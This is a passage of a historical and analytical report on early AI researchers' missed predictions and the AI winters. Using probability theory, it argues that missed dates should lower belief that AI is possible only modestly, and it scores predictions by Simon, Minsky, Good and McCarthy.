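# Missed AI deadlines and belief in what AI could do

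## Claims about possibility, method and date

In the fifteen years after the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College that gave artificial intelligence (AI) its name, several of the field's founders predicted that computers would translate foreign languages, beat the world chess champion, prove theorems and, before long, do most of what a human mind can do. Some of them named a year. The promised machines did not arrive on time, official reviewers wrote harsh reports, and some funders withdrew their money. Decades later, computers do translate, play chess better than any person and prove theorems.

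That sequence has become a cautionary tale about researchers who promise too much too soon and lead everyone else to disbelieve them, even about things that turn out to be true. People who expect very capable AI within a few years and warn of its dangers have a stake in whether the tale is accurate.

### Three kinds of claim

A possibility claim is a statement that people can in principle build a machine to do a certain thing, with no date given. A method claim is a statement that a particular technique or research programme will produce such a machine. A timing claim is a statement that the machine will be built by a given date, or that it has a given probability of being built by then. The date in a timing claim is missed if it passes without the predicted result.

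Early researchers often mixed claims about possibility, method and date, but some of their statements fit fairly clearly into one category. *Funding a Revolution* (National Research Council, 1999) records that the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop proposed to work from the conjecture that every feature of intelligence "can in principle be so precisely described that a machine" could simulate it, which is only a claim about possibility. A year after the workshop, one of its participants, Herbert Simon, said in a talk that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In a study of old AI forecasts, Muehlhauser (2016) traced this claim about timing to its original text. On method, Simon and the other leaders of the field preferred writing programs that manipulated symbols by coded rules of logic to training networks of simulated neurons, as the historian Thomas Haigh notes in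 *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM.

A forecast can make separate claims about possibility, method and date, and some can be right while others are wrong. Suppose that in 1900 an engineer tells the council of a dry island that the sea can supply the whole town with drinking water, that freezing sea water and melting the ice will remove the salt, and that the taps will run by 1905. If the freezing plant never works, but another firm supplies the island in 1930 by boiling sea water and collecting the steam, the engineer was right about what was possible but wrong about the method and the date. If the freezing plant works, but not until 1912, only the date was wrong. If freezing never works but a competitor's boilers supply the town in 1904, only the method was wrong.

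If the water arrives at all, by any method and in any year, the claim that it was possible is true. A missed date alone does not settle that claim. A councillor who turns on a dry tap in 1906 has learned for certain only that the predicted date was wrong.

### The usual story

In the usual story, AI researchers made large promises, missed their dates, drew critical official reports and so brought on an "AI winter". *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (2018) lists two winters, one from 1974 to 1980, which began when the public and the media questioned the field's promises, and another from 1987 to 1993. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, describes a repeating cycle in which apparent breakthroughs lead to confident predictions, governments and companies invest heavily, and disappointment follows. The story still shapes advice to researchers.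 *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) discusses the 1980s boom in expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. Senator concludes that researchers let excitement override careful analysis, that a winter resulted, and that the field should be careful about what it claims for today's language models.

An AI winter here means a period of reduced funding and confidence in AI. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025), in *Semantic Web and Software Agents*, also include reduced progress and say that a winter typically follows unmet expectations or technological limits. This report leaves out both additions because funding can fall while research goes well, and because naming unmet expectations as a typical cause in the definition makes it awkward to ask whether they were the cause. Historians generally accept that there was a winter in the late 1980s and 1990s, but whether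 there was one in the 1970s is disputed.

The phrase "AI winter" was in circulation by 1984, when Drew McDermott of Yale opened a panel at the main American AI conference by describing a worst case. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) put the scenario into print. In it, every start-up fails, the large companies lose interest, and researchers hurriedly rename their projects because nobody will pay for anything connected with AI. McDermott did not think this likely. According to Mitchell, a new winter began about five years later.

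### Chronology, 1954 to 1993

Most of these dates come from the National Research Council and Muehlhauser. In machine translation, a computer translates text from one human language to another.

- 1954: IBM and Georgetown University demonstrate machine translation on 49 selected Russian sentences, with a vocabulary of 250 words.
- 1956: The Dartmouth workshop meets.
- 1957: Simon gives computers ten years to take the world chess title.
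- 1962: The US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) opens a computing office, which soon becomes the main funder of AI.
- 1966: The ALPAC committee reports unfavourably on machine translation, and American funding for it dries up.
- 1969: Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert publish proofs of what simple neural networks cannot do.
- 1969: Congress passes the Mansfield Amendment, which restricts the military to basic research with a direct use in its own work.
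- 1971: ARPA begins a five-year programme on computer understanding of continuous speech.
- 1973: Britain's Science Research Council publishes James Lighthill's sceptical survey of AI.
- 1976: The speech programme ends, and DARPA does not fund the intended sequel.
- 1981: Japan announces the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers.
- 1983: DARPA announces the Strategic Computing Program, with $1 billion planned over ten years.
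- 1984: American researchers debate the prospect of an "AI Winter".
- 1987: The market for Lisp machines, expensive computers designed to run AI programs, collapses.
- 1993: Strategic Computing comes to an end.

### Who paid

In the United States, the field started with private money. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the Dartmouth workshop, despite the doubts of one of its directors. The military soon became the main funder. The Air Force paid for almost all of the Logic Theorist, a program that Simon and Allen Newell used to prove theorems in logic, and the Navy supported the perceptron, the best-known early neural network.

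After 1962, ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world put together, according to Haigh's account in Communications of the ACM. Most of that money went to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Stanford, without formal competition or any commitment to specific results. One large ARPA project at MIT put roughly a third of its $2.3 million annual budget into AI, with few stated objectives. Funding was still concentrated in 1984, when DARPA supplied about $78 million of the roughly $106 million in federal spending on AI, according to figures that the National Research Council reproduces.

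Britain had an even narrower base. The Science Research Council, which distributed government money for university science, had helped set up the AI department at Edinburgh in the 1960s. By the early 1970s the two main centres, Edinburgh and Sussex, both wanted more money for expensive American computers (Bushell, *Brain boxes*, 2025). The council would have had to find that money, and it also commissioned Lighthill's survey.

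Haigh gives three reasons why AI was so vulnerable to changes of attitude at government agencies. A handful of well-connected laboratories did most of the work, the work needed large and expensive machines, and for decades it produced little that a company might want to buy. A single agency's change of policy could therefore cut the field's income sharply without changing what most computer scientists believed, so funding is a poor measure of general opinion. The laboratories also depended on persuading rich sponsors that, in Haigh's words, "spectacular success was just around the corner", which gave researchers a standing reason to attach near dates to claims that didn't need them.

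### What would have to be true

The usual story is a chain, and it holds only if all four of these statements do:

- Researchers missed the dates they had named.
- The missed dates lowered belief in the possibility claim.
- That loss of belief, and not something else, cut money or attention.
- The possibility claim was correct.

Showing that someone missed a predicted date requires an original text, a definite prediction and a year. Secondhand quotations are weak evidence. *Life* magazine reported in 1970 that Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and Muehlhauser found many errors in the article, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". A vague target also makes a miss hard to establish. DARPA's speech programme aimed for a system that could follow connected speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. HARPY, one of the systems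 built at Carnegie Mellon University, came close to the goals and may have exceeded them. But nobody had fully settled at the outset how to test the results, and some DARPA managers concluded that the programme had failed.

It is harder to establish what people believed. To show that missed deadlines convinced people AI was impossible, we need evidence of what they thought before and after a date passed, and that evidence has to separate "never" from "not soon". The best support would be a former believer who wrote, after the date, that AI was impossible and gave the missed date as the reason. Critics who had thought it impossible from the start don't support the claim, nor do believers who merely moved the date. John McCarthy, another founder of the field, seems to have moved the date. According to the roboticist Hans Moravec, McCarthy set up Stanford's AI project in 1963, aiming to build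 a fully intelligent machine within a decade; by 1977 he was telling a reporter that the necessary breakthroughs would take "five to 500 years".

Muehlhauser interprets the histories as showing that few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect after about 1973, partly because they had learned from the earlier failures. This suggests they stopped expecting it soon, but they may still have thought it was possible. Surveys barely help settle the question. In 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when a machine would have adult human intelligence: 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. The last group could include both people who expected it by 2030 and people who thought it would never happen. Muehlhauser knows of no other expert survey on the timing until 2005, so nobody can track expert opinion through the supposed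 AI winters.

Some loss of belief would have been reasonable in any case. A funder who became somewhat less confident after ten years of disappointing results may have been reasoning well. The cautionary tale is about discredit, which here means lowering belief in a claim, or willingness to act on it, by more than the evidence warrants.

The most direct evidence that disbelief led to funding cuts would be minutes or letters in which a funder gives it as the reason. There are many other possible causes. The Mansfield Amendment came out of public unease about the military's influence over university science during the Vietnam War, and it applied to all basic research, regardless of how accurate its predictions had been. Lisp machines lost their customers to new general-purpose workstations. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, shows that the Science Research Council gave Lighthill's supposedly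 independent survey a preliminary steer. *NLP Meets the World* (2025) reports that James Hendler, a computer scientist, attributed the winter of the 1980s to several simultaneous conditions, including an earlier fall in American government funding, and that he also faulted AI researchers for disowning expert systems that were doing well in industry.

The panellists of 1984 already disagreed about whether disappointment would lead to funding cuts. Roger Schank of Yale, who admitted he had missed a ten-year promise of his own, feared that the presidents of disappointed companies would complain to the top of the Defense Department. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon went through four kinds of mistaken expectation and could not see clearly how any of them would lead to a cut. He thought people who had expected too much would just become better informed. His argument is a useful corrective to the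 usual story, which tends to treat the withdrawal of funding as an automatic result of disappointment. But it was a forecast, and the slump that followed counts somewhat against it.

Changing labels also complicate the accounts. A 1989 plan to extend Strategic Computing replaced "machine intelligence" with "software" among its goals. Galanos, in *To Have Done with The Metaphor of Summers and Winters*, treats this as part of a wider habit of continuing AI research under other names. After about 1990 the programme was absorbed into a government initiative on supercomputers and networks, according to *Computer technology* in Issues in Science and Technology. A fall in spending on "AI" in those years could therefore be a real cut, a change of priorities or partly a change of name.

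Claims about possibility are easiest to check for single tasks. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, thirty years after Simon's date. In the same year Dragon Systems began selling a program that took dictation in continuous speech, with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. Its technique went back to work at Carnegie Mellon under the speech programme that DARPA had dropped. That technique used statistics about which words and sounds follow one another, while most of the competing teams had relied on rules of English and knowledge of the speaker's situation. A sceptic who said in 1976 that rules and context would never be enough had a good point about method, but would have been wrong to say that machines could not take dictation.

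To show that people wrongly stopped believing a true claim, a report must also show that the missed date, the loss of belief and the later success all concern that same claim. A missed date in chess, a budget cut in translation and a later success in speech recognition do not show this, because they concern different claims.

### Hindsight

People still quote the most extravagant claims about when AI would achieve things, and the claims about what it could do that came true. This selection makes early researchers look reckless about dates and prophetic about everything else, and it makes the doubters look foolish. Fewer people recall that Simon also expected machines to displace professionals until more of the workforce were "mahouts and wheelbarrow pushers" and fewer were scientists.

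Participants' accounts are also slanted. Haigh points out that any DARPA slowdown in the 1970s fell hardest on a few elite laboratories, whose members were also the most likely to give keynote speeches and write memoirs. Histories can also omit whole lines of work. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen put sixteen published charts of AI's ups and downs on a common scale and found that they generally show 1995 to 2010 as a winter. None mentions software agents (programs that act on a user's behalf) or the Semantic Web (an effort to make web pages readable by reasoning programs), although both drew a great deal of research in those years.

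Agents also show how much the list of vindicated claims depends on when someone compiles it. A 1996 review warned that information businesses that ignored agent technology might be committing "commercial hara-kiri". Within a few years, its author had conceded that expectations were too high. Someone listing AI's failed promises in 2005 could fairly have included agents, but they are now central to the industry's plans.

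A funder in 1966 or 1973 faced many claims about what machines could do, some true and some false, without a list showing which were which. Whether the funder believed too little depends on the evidence available then, including how often similar claims had proved true. The later success of the famous claims does not establish that rate.

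## What a missed date should do to belief

Some loss of belief after a missed date is reasonable, and probability theory can quantify it. In the dry island example, a councillor thought before 1905 that it was likely but not certain that the sea could supply the town with drinking water. The date has passed and the tap is still dry. How far should the councillor's confidence fall?

### One missed date

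How much the missed date should change the councillor's belief depends on two probabilities the councillor assigned before the deadline. Let $p$ be the probability that people can in principle get the town's water from the sea (the possibility claim). Let $q$ be the probability that the water would arrive by 1905 *if* that claim is true.

There are two ways to end up at a dry tap. The thing may be possible but late, which had probability $p(1-q)$ in advance. Or it may be impossible, which had probability $1-p$, and then the tap was bound to be dry. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability on new evidence, divides the first of these by the total:

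$$P(\text{possible} \mid \text{date missed}) = \frac{p(1-q)}{p(1-q) + (1-p)}$$

Suppose $p$ was 0.8. If the councillor gave the date one chance in ten ($q = 0.1$), belief in the possibility claim should now be 0.72/0.92, or 0.78. If $q$ was 0.5, it should be 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. If $q$ was 0.9, it should be 0.08/0.28, or 0.29.

In odds, the councillor began at 4 to 1 in favour, and the miss multiplies those odds by $1-q$. So a miss should lower a listener's belief that the thing is possible only to the extent that they believed the date. A councillor who had dismissed the 1905 date as salesman's talk should become only about two percentage points less confident. Anyone who says afterwards both "I never believed that date" and "this shows it can't be done" is using a low $q$ for the first statement and a high $q$ for the second.

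$q$ is the listener's estimate, so the engineer's confidence in the 1905 date matters only as far as the councillor shared it. Two sensible people can therefore lower their belief by very different amounts after the same miss, and a historian who wants to know whether a funder overreacted has to find out what the funder had expected. Where no record survives, the formula still limits the possible explanations. A funder whose belief fell from 0.8 to below 0.29 must have thought the date more than 90% likely to be met (if the thing was possible at all), had other evidence, or overreacted.

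The formula also shows that no number of misses can change $p$ if it is exactly 0 or 1. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, give the example of Sherlock Holmes, who is sure that one of six plaster busts contains a pearl. Each empty bust leaves him just as sure and only raises the chance that the pearl is in the next one.

Few people do this arithmetic well by instinct. Falk and colleagues asked students about a lost letter that had an 80% chance of being in an eight-drawer desk. The right answers are 78% after one empty drawer, 67% after four and 33% after seven, and none of the 61 students found them. A common mistake was to subtract ten percentage points for each empty drawer, which leaves 10% after seven. Discredit after a missed date is the same kind of mistake, because belief should fall, but not nearly so far.

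### Trust in the forecaster

Most people who hear a technical forecast can't check it. They believe it because they trust the speaker, so a missed date is also evidence about how reliable the speaker is.

To see that effect by itself, suppose the engineer had also promised to finish a harbour wall by 1903, and didn't. Everyone knows that people can build harbour walls, so the late wall is no direct evidence about sea water. Before the miss, the councillor thought the engineer was 80% likely to be careful and 20% likely to be a boaster. Say careful engineers miss one such date in five and boasters miss four in five. The chance that the engineer was careful and missed the date was 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16, and the chance that the engineer was a boaster and missed it was 0.2 × 0.8, also 0.16. Because the two are equal, the councillor's trust in the engineer should fall from 80% to 50%.

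Two councillors both start out 80% sure that the sea can supply the town. One knows no chemistry and relies on the engineer's word. This councillor gives the claim a 90% chance if the engineer is careful and 40% if the engineer is a boaster, the same as with no advice at all. Before the wall was late, the councillor thought the engineer was 80% likely to be careful, so the claim's probability was 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.80. After the delay, the councillor thinks the engineer is only 50% likely to be careful, so the probability falls to 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.65.

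The other councillor once boiled sea water in a kettle, held a cold plate in the steam and found that the drops tasted fresh. This councillor doubts only whether anyone can do it for a whole town. The late wall lowers this councillor's opinion of the engineer just as much, but belief in the possibility claim stays at 0.80, because the kettle result didn't depend on the engineer's character.

There is a floor under the first councillor's loss. Even certainty that the engineer was a boaster would only bring belief back to 40%, where it would have been had the engineer never spoken. Going lower needs some further reason. (When the missed date and the possibility claim concern the same thing, this loss should not be added to the one in the previous section. The councillor's $q$ already reflects any doubts about the engineer.)

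This is also the only legitimate way for a miss on one subject to lower belief about another. A missed date for computer chess is very weak evidence about machine translation, but someone who relied only on the same researcher's word for both could reasonably become less sure of both.

In the 1960s, readers could examine at least one argument for the possibility of AI without trusting a forecaster. One of the field's harshest critics, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, set it out in a paper for the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) attacked the optimism of AI researchers, but it also went through the reasoning that the brain is a physical object, that mathematics can describe physical processes, and that a digital computer with enough memory and time can work through the mathematics. Dreyfus accepted this in principle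 but thought it was of no practical use, since nobody knew the equations and solving even the simplest would take far too long.

The argument has gaps, since it gives no method for building a thinking machine and no date for one. A reader convinced by it had no reason to expect such a machine soon, so a missed date does not weaken the argument.

### Repeated misses

One missed date might be bad luck. What about decades of them?

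The classic tool here is Laplace's rule of succession. It treats each attempt as having the same unknown chance of success, and starts by regarding every value of that chance as equally likely. After $n$ failures and no successes, the chance that the next attempt works is $1/(n+2)$. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) applies the rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning programs that can do virtually any intellectual task as well as a person and as cheaply. It counts each year since 1956 as one attempt. Before any failures, the rule gives absurdly high chances of AGI, 50% in the first year and 91% within the first ten.

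Ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, so Davidson lets the user choose a lower starting figure. In his standard version, if the chance of success in the first year is $1/N$, the chance in the next year after $n$ failed years is $1/(N+n)$. After 64 failures, someone who began at 1 in 10 should drop steeply to 1 in 74, while someone who began at 1 in 300 should drop only slightly, to 1 in 364.

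Davidson also tried assigning a 20% chance to AGI being impossible, or $p = 0.8$. In his model, if AGI is possible, the chance of success within $n$ years is $n/(N+n-1)$. Substituting this for $q$ in the formula above shows how a long run of failures should change the belief that AGI is possible. The table's last column restates Davidson's results, and the same formula gives the figures for 1966 and 1973, after ten and seventeen failed years.

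| Chance of success in first year | Even odds of success within | Belief that AGI is possible, 1956 | 1966 | 1973 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9 years | 80% | 65% | 58% | 33% |
| 1 in 20 | 19 years | 80% | 72% | 68% | 48% |
| 1 in 100 | 99 years | 80% | 78% | 77% | 71% |
| 1 in 300 | 299 years | 80% | 79% | 79% | 77% |

Someone who had taken the ten-year predictions literally had good reason to be much less sure that AGI was possible by the time Lighthill's survey came out in 1973, but should still have thought it more likely possible than not. People who had expected AGI to take a century had almost no reason to change their minds about whether it was possible. Davidson concludes that the failure to build AGI so far mainly counts against very short timelines.

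These figures are a rough guide, and some of the assumptions behind them are doubtful. Calling 1956 a "trial" at building a complete mind is odd, since nobody was in a position to attempt one. Davidson considers starting the count in 2000 instead, around when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable. The early failures would then hardly count, because the machines were too weak for a fair test. But counting researchers' working years or computing power instead of calendar years makes the failures count for more. The model also ignores partial progress, so it gives the same figure to a field that has solved half its problems as to one that has solved none.

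Whichever count is right, the number of missed predictions is the wrong measure of failure, because if five colleagues all predict something for 1967 and it doesn't happen, that is one failure rather than five.

A fall in belief does not always justify giving up. In the desk problem, each empty drawer lowers the chance that the letter is somewhere in the desk but raises the chance that it is in the *next* drawer, from 10% for the first to 33% for the eighth. Anyone who thought the first drawer worth opening should therefore be keener to open the last. *Never-ending Search for Innovation* (Benkert and Letina, 2024) has a related result for research. It models an investor choosing among several projects, at most one of which can succeed, and finds that if a search is worth starting, it is best never to stop before success, even though success may never come.

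In Davidson's model, by contrast, next year's chance of success falls with each failure. The desk is different because it has a known last drawer, so each empty one narrows the search. AI in the 1960s had no agreed list of approaches to work through, so Davidson's model seems to fit it better. On that model, a funder could sensibly cut the budget after ten bad years while still thinking that somebody would eventually build the machine.

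### Dreyfus and the successful first step

Dreyfus made the best case that the missed deadlines counted against AI itself, and his evidence went beyond the dates themselves. He looked at what had happened between the promise and the deadline, and in one branch of the field after another he found quick success on easy problems followed by a stall.

In 1956 a program at Los Alamos beat a weak chess player on a reduced board. Nine years later, by Dreyfus's account, the only advance was that programs could use a full-sized board, and they still played poorly. The Logic Theorist proved 38 of the 52 theorems its makers gave it. A more general problem solver followed, but by the end of 1962 Newell conceded that most of the difficulties in organising such programs were still at least partly unsolved.

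Dreyfus thought the stalls had a common cause. The programs listed possibilities and searched through them, but the number of possibilities grows very fast as a problem gets larger. This combinatorial explosion is manageable in checkers but not in chess. The programmers hoped to find rules of thumb that would cut the search down. Dreyfus replied that people don't seem to search this way. He quoted a chess player thinking aloud who notices that a rook is undefended, and only then starts working through moves. If that is right, the early programs did well on exactly the problems where listing is enough, and their success didn't show that they could solve the rest. Dreyfus compared the researchers' idea of progress to that of a man who climbs a tree and reports that he is getting nearer the moon.

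In his later book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus called this mistake the "fallacy of the successful first step" and credited the phrase to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Bar-Hillel had observed in a 1960 survey of machine translation that researchers solved many problems in the first years, but these were the simplest, and the few that remained were very hard. The fallacy is to assume that early success shows how much of the work is done.

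A missed date is stronger evidence against the forecasters' claim when progress has stalled. Suppose the island's freezing plant produced 10 litres a day in 1901, then 100, then 1,000, but still fell short of the town's needs in 1905. A plant that produced 10 litres a day every year would also have missed the date, but its record would be much worse news. We can account for the difference by multiplying the odds that the claim is true by the probability of the whole record if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. If a stall is a third as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, odds of 4 to 1 become 4 to 3, and belief falls from 80% to 57%.

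A freezing plant stuck at 10 litres is evidence against freezing. It counts against the possibility claim only to the extent that the councillor was relying on freezing. If the councillor's 80% consisted of 50% for freezing working and 30% for freezing failing but some other method working, ruling out freezing would lower it to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2), or 60%. The same reasoning applies to AI. Dreyfus's evidence concerned programs that search through explicit symbols, and even a conclusive case against those would have left a substantial chance that machines built some other way could work.

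Dreyfus was more careful about this than his reputation suggests. From the slowdown and the failed predictions he inferred that the limit of the existing approach "may be near", and he wrote that only experiment could show how far improved programs and faster machines would push it. He argued on separate grounds that digital computers must have a limit somewhere, because they need information in discrete, unambiguous pieces and everyday life doesn't come that way. Someone betting on a horse race might need to know that the horse is allergic to goldenrod or that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner, and nobody can list every such fact in advance. That is an impossibility claim, at least for digital computers, but its strength doesn't depend on whether researchers had predicted any dates. Seymour Papert of MIT also distinguished the empirical parts of the case from the purely philosophical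 ones in his fierce reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968).

Even Dreyfus's philosophical argument left open the possibility of computers "of an entirely different sort", with the brain as the only existing model. The comparison with alchemy in his title also fits the distinction between method and possibility. The alchemists had the wrong method, but their goal was possible, and as Dreyfus noted, people eventually got gold from lead by working on the atomic nucleus.

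Dreyfus's 1965 list of things that digital computers could not be programmed to do included translation, recognizing varied and distorted patterns, and handling problems that nobody has neatly set out in advance. Digital computers now do all of them, mostly by simulating large neural networks, so he was wrong about digital computers, though largely right that hand-written symbols and rules would not be enough. In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992) described the symbolic approach as a "degenerating research program". The term comes from the philosopher Imre Lakatos and means a line of work that starts impressively in a narrow area, meets problems that keep resisting it, and loses its researchers once a better alternative appears, which in this case was neural networks. Dreyfus added that the symbolic approach's failure "does not mean that this sort of AI is impossible", since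 nobody had proved that it was, though he saw no reason to think it could ever succeed.

Bar-Hillel warned that early success is poor evidence that the goal is near, but the critics of AI did not draw a consequence of this. A listener who understood the warning should have given the early dates a low probability and so, by the formula, should have lost little belief that AI was possible when those dates passed. Listeners who had committed the fallacy should have lost the most. Some of them may also have come to think AI possible because of the early demonstrations, and they had reason to go back to whatever they thought before, much as the councillor with no chemistry falls back to 40%.

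### When a miss is strong evidence

Sometimes a missed date should greatly reduce belief in the thing predicted. Suppose a geologist maps the island's rocks and predicts a freshwater lake 50 metres down. The drill goes through 2 metres a day, so it should reach water on day 25. On day 40 the drill is 80 metres down, in dry rock. The geologist derived both the lake and the date from the same map, so anyone who believed in the lake should have been almost certain of the date. If belief in the lake was $p = 0.8$ and the chance of meeting the date if the lake existed was $q = 0.95$, the miss lowers belief in the lake to 17%.

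If the drill broke on day 3, though, the councillor learns nothing about the lake when day 25 passes without water. A missed date is evidence against a claim only if somebody carried out the attempt that was supposed to meet it. This matters for AI because some programmes lost their funding partway through.

Early AI researchers sometimes tied the date to the claim, as the geologist did. In 1958 Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw wrote that "only moderate extrapolation is required" from existing programs to reach their ten-year goals. When the goals went unmet, that was strong evidence against the idea that existing methods were nearly good enough. Newell and Simon later wrote that the main evidence for their symbolic theory of intelligence was the lack of any specific rival. For anyone who accepted this, the belief that machines could think depended on a single method. The failure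 of symbolic programs would have given that person good reason to doubt that machines could think at all, but it would not have given the same reason to someone persuaded by the physical argument about the brain.

Douglas Lenat's Cyc project was such a bet. Lenat planned to spend ten years writing down, in a form a computer could use, the millions of everyday facts and rules of thumb that people take for granted. Midway through, according to Dreyfus, he gave the project a 60% chance of success. A listener who accepted that figure and was 80% sure that facts and rules could ever capture common sense would have had a $q$ of 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. If the project then ran its full ten years and failed, that listener's belief in the method should have dropped to 50%.

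## The written predictions and how each turned out

Lenat gave a probability that Cyc would succeed, which made it easy to say how much a failure should change people's beliefs. The founders of AI rarely gave probabilities. They named years, and later writers have shortened their predictions, changed their dates and, in at least one case, probably invented one. We need the original wording to judge how much the missed deadlines should have lowered belief in what AI could do.

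The best-known predictions come from Simon, Newell, Minsky, McCarthy and the mathematician and cryptologist I. J. Good. Muehlhauser quotes Simon, Minsky and Good at length, so a reader can check the context, but these quotations are second-hand. The extracts from Simon and Newell's 1957 talk are also second-hand, taken from *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist. McCarthy made his prediction as a bet with David Levy, then the Scottish chess champion.

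In the table, a possibility claim counts as true if some machine has done the thing, and as open if none has.

| Prediction | Due | Date | Expected method | Possibility, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer is world chess champion | 1967 | Missed by 30 years | Rules of thumb like a person's; fast search won instead | True |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer discovers and proves an important theorem | 1967 | Missed | Hand-written rules of thumb; a neural network did it | True |
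| Simon and Newell, 1957: critics find considerable aesthetic value in a computer's music | 1967 | No agreed test | Hand-written rules of thumb | No agreed test |
| Simon, 1960: machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 | Missed | Hand-written symbolic programs, which fell short | Partly true |
| Minsky, 1961: an IBM 704 could read print, and eventually handwriting, faster than a person | No date | No date | The right program on a 1950s computer; unproven | True of later machines |
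| Minsky, 1967: the problem of AI is "substantially solved" | The 1990s ("within a generation") | Missed | None given | Largely true |
| Minsky, as quoted in *Life*, 1970: a machine has average human intelligence | 1973 to 1978 | No score, because Minsky denied saying it | None given | No score |
| Good, 1965: an "ultraintelligent machine" exists, more probably than not | 2000 | Missed | A design drawn from theories of the brain; undecided | Open |
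| McCarthy, 1968: a program beats David Levy at chess | August 1978 | Missed by 11 years | An "intelligent" program; brute force won instead | True |

### Ten years from 1957

*Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958) is a talk Simon gave on 14 November 1957 at a banquet in Pittsburgh. The audience worked in operations research, which uses mathematics to plan things like factory schedules. Simon told them that their methods suited problems they could state in numbers and solve by a known procedure, but that most of an executive's decisions weren't like that. New programs could tackle the other kind of problem with heuristics, rules of thumb that often lead to a solution but don't guarantee one.

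Four predictions followed, all for the next ten years. Those about chess, theorems and music are in the table. The chess prediction included the condition "unless the rules bar it from competition". The fourth was that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs "or of qualitative statements". Conversable Economist seems to have cut that last phrase short, because nearly any theory would satisfy it as quoted. This prediction concerns psychologists' choices rather than machines' abilities. The music prediction is also hard to score, because Simon did not specify which critics would have to agree, and he had already heard from someone he trusted that the music of the ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois was aesthetically interesting.

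Simon warned the audience that there were still very few successful heuristic programs. One learned to tell the letter A from the letter O, one from his own group found proofs in logic, another designed small electric motors, and another played a fair game of checkers. A listener who took the warning seriously had reason to think the ten-year dates were unlikely to be met, whatever they thought about machines in general.

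The talk also contained a bolder claim, with no deadline, that "any large high-speed computer" could show intuition, insight and learning if someone wrote the right program. As a claim about the computers of 1957, this looks far too strong, because the programs that now come closest to showing those abilities need vastly more computing power than those machines had.

### "Any work that a man can do"

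In his most quoted sentence, Simon predicted that machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do" within twenty years. Writers often date it to 1965, when it appeared in his book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*. Muehlhauser quotes it from a 1960 text, which moves the deadline from 1985 to 1980. Machines did not have this capability by either date.

Muehlhauser doubts that Simon was talking about human-level AI, because the passage goes on to list work that people would keep, such as operating earth-moving equipment, some kinds of unusual problem solving and face-to-face service. But Simon derived that list from comparative advantage, the economic principle that people gain by doing what they are relatively best at, even if someone else is better at everything. Machines that could do every job would still leave some jobs to people as long as the machines were scarce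 or expensive. Simon wrote one sentence about what was technologically possible and a separate one about what would happen economically.

Simon's other statements from 1960 also support the literal reading. Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, quotes him as expecting the technical ability to replace "any and all human functions in organizations" in much less than 25 years. Simon also thought computers would duplicate the brain's problem-solving and information-handling powers within a decade. A listener could therefore have taken 1970, 1980 or some year before 1985 as the deadline.

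### Minsky and Good

Minsky set a looser deadline. In 1967 he was convinced that "within a generation" few areas of intellect would remain out of reach for machines. If a generation is 25 or 30 years, the deadline fell in the 1990s. In 1961, at 33, he had said only that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within "our lifetime". Because he said "may", that claim would not be wrong even if machines failed to do so in that time.

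The *Life* quotation is much more extreme, but it shouldn't count against Minsky. He wrote a long rebuttal at the time, and in an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation "made up". Others also complained about the article. Bert Raphael, who worked on the Stanford robot Shakey, said that the journalist, Brad Darrach, described the robot hurrying from office to office even though the team had never demonstrated it for him. Raphael also said that many of the quotations were imaginary or out of context. It is less clear what Minsky did believe in 1970. He later recalled agreeing with McCarthy that an intelligent machine might take four to four hundred years, but Muehlhauser found no record of him saying so before 1981.

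Good published several predictions, which show how his expectations changed. In 1959 he guessed that "a really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he guessed 1978 for machines that could take over the hardest problems of science. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine around 1994, give or take ten years, sixteen years later than his 1962 guess.

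*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build one in the twentieth century. That is close to a stated probability, so the formula for a missed date applies directly. Suppose a reader was 95% sure that such a machine was possible and took Good to mean a 55% chance by 2000. When the century ended without one, that reader should still have been 89% sure that it was possible (0.40/0.45).

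### The bet with Levy

In August 1968, nine months after Simon and Newell's ten-year deadline passed, McCarthy predicted that a program would beat Levy within ten years. He had just lost a friendly game to Levy at a party in Edinburgh, during a workshop organised by Donald Michie, who headed the university's machine intelligence department. Levy offered to bet £500, more than half his annual salary, that McCarthy was wrong. McCarthy accepted, and Michie took on half of his stake.

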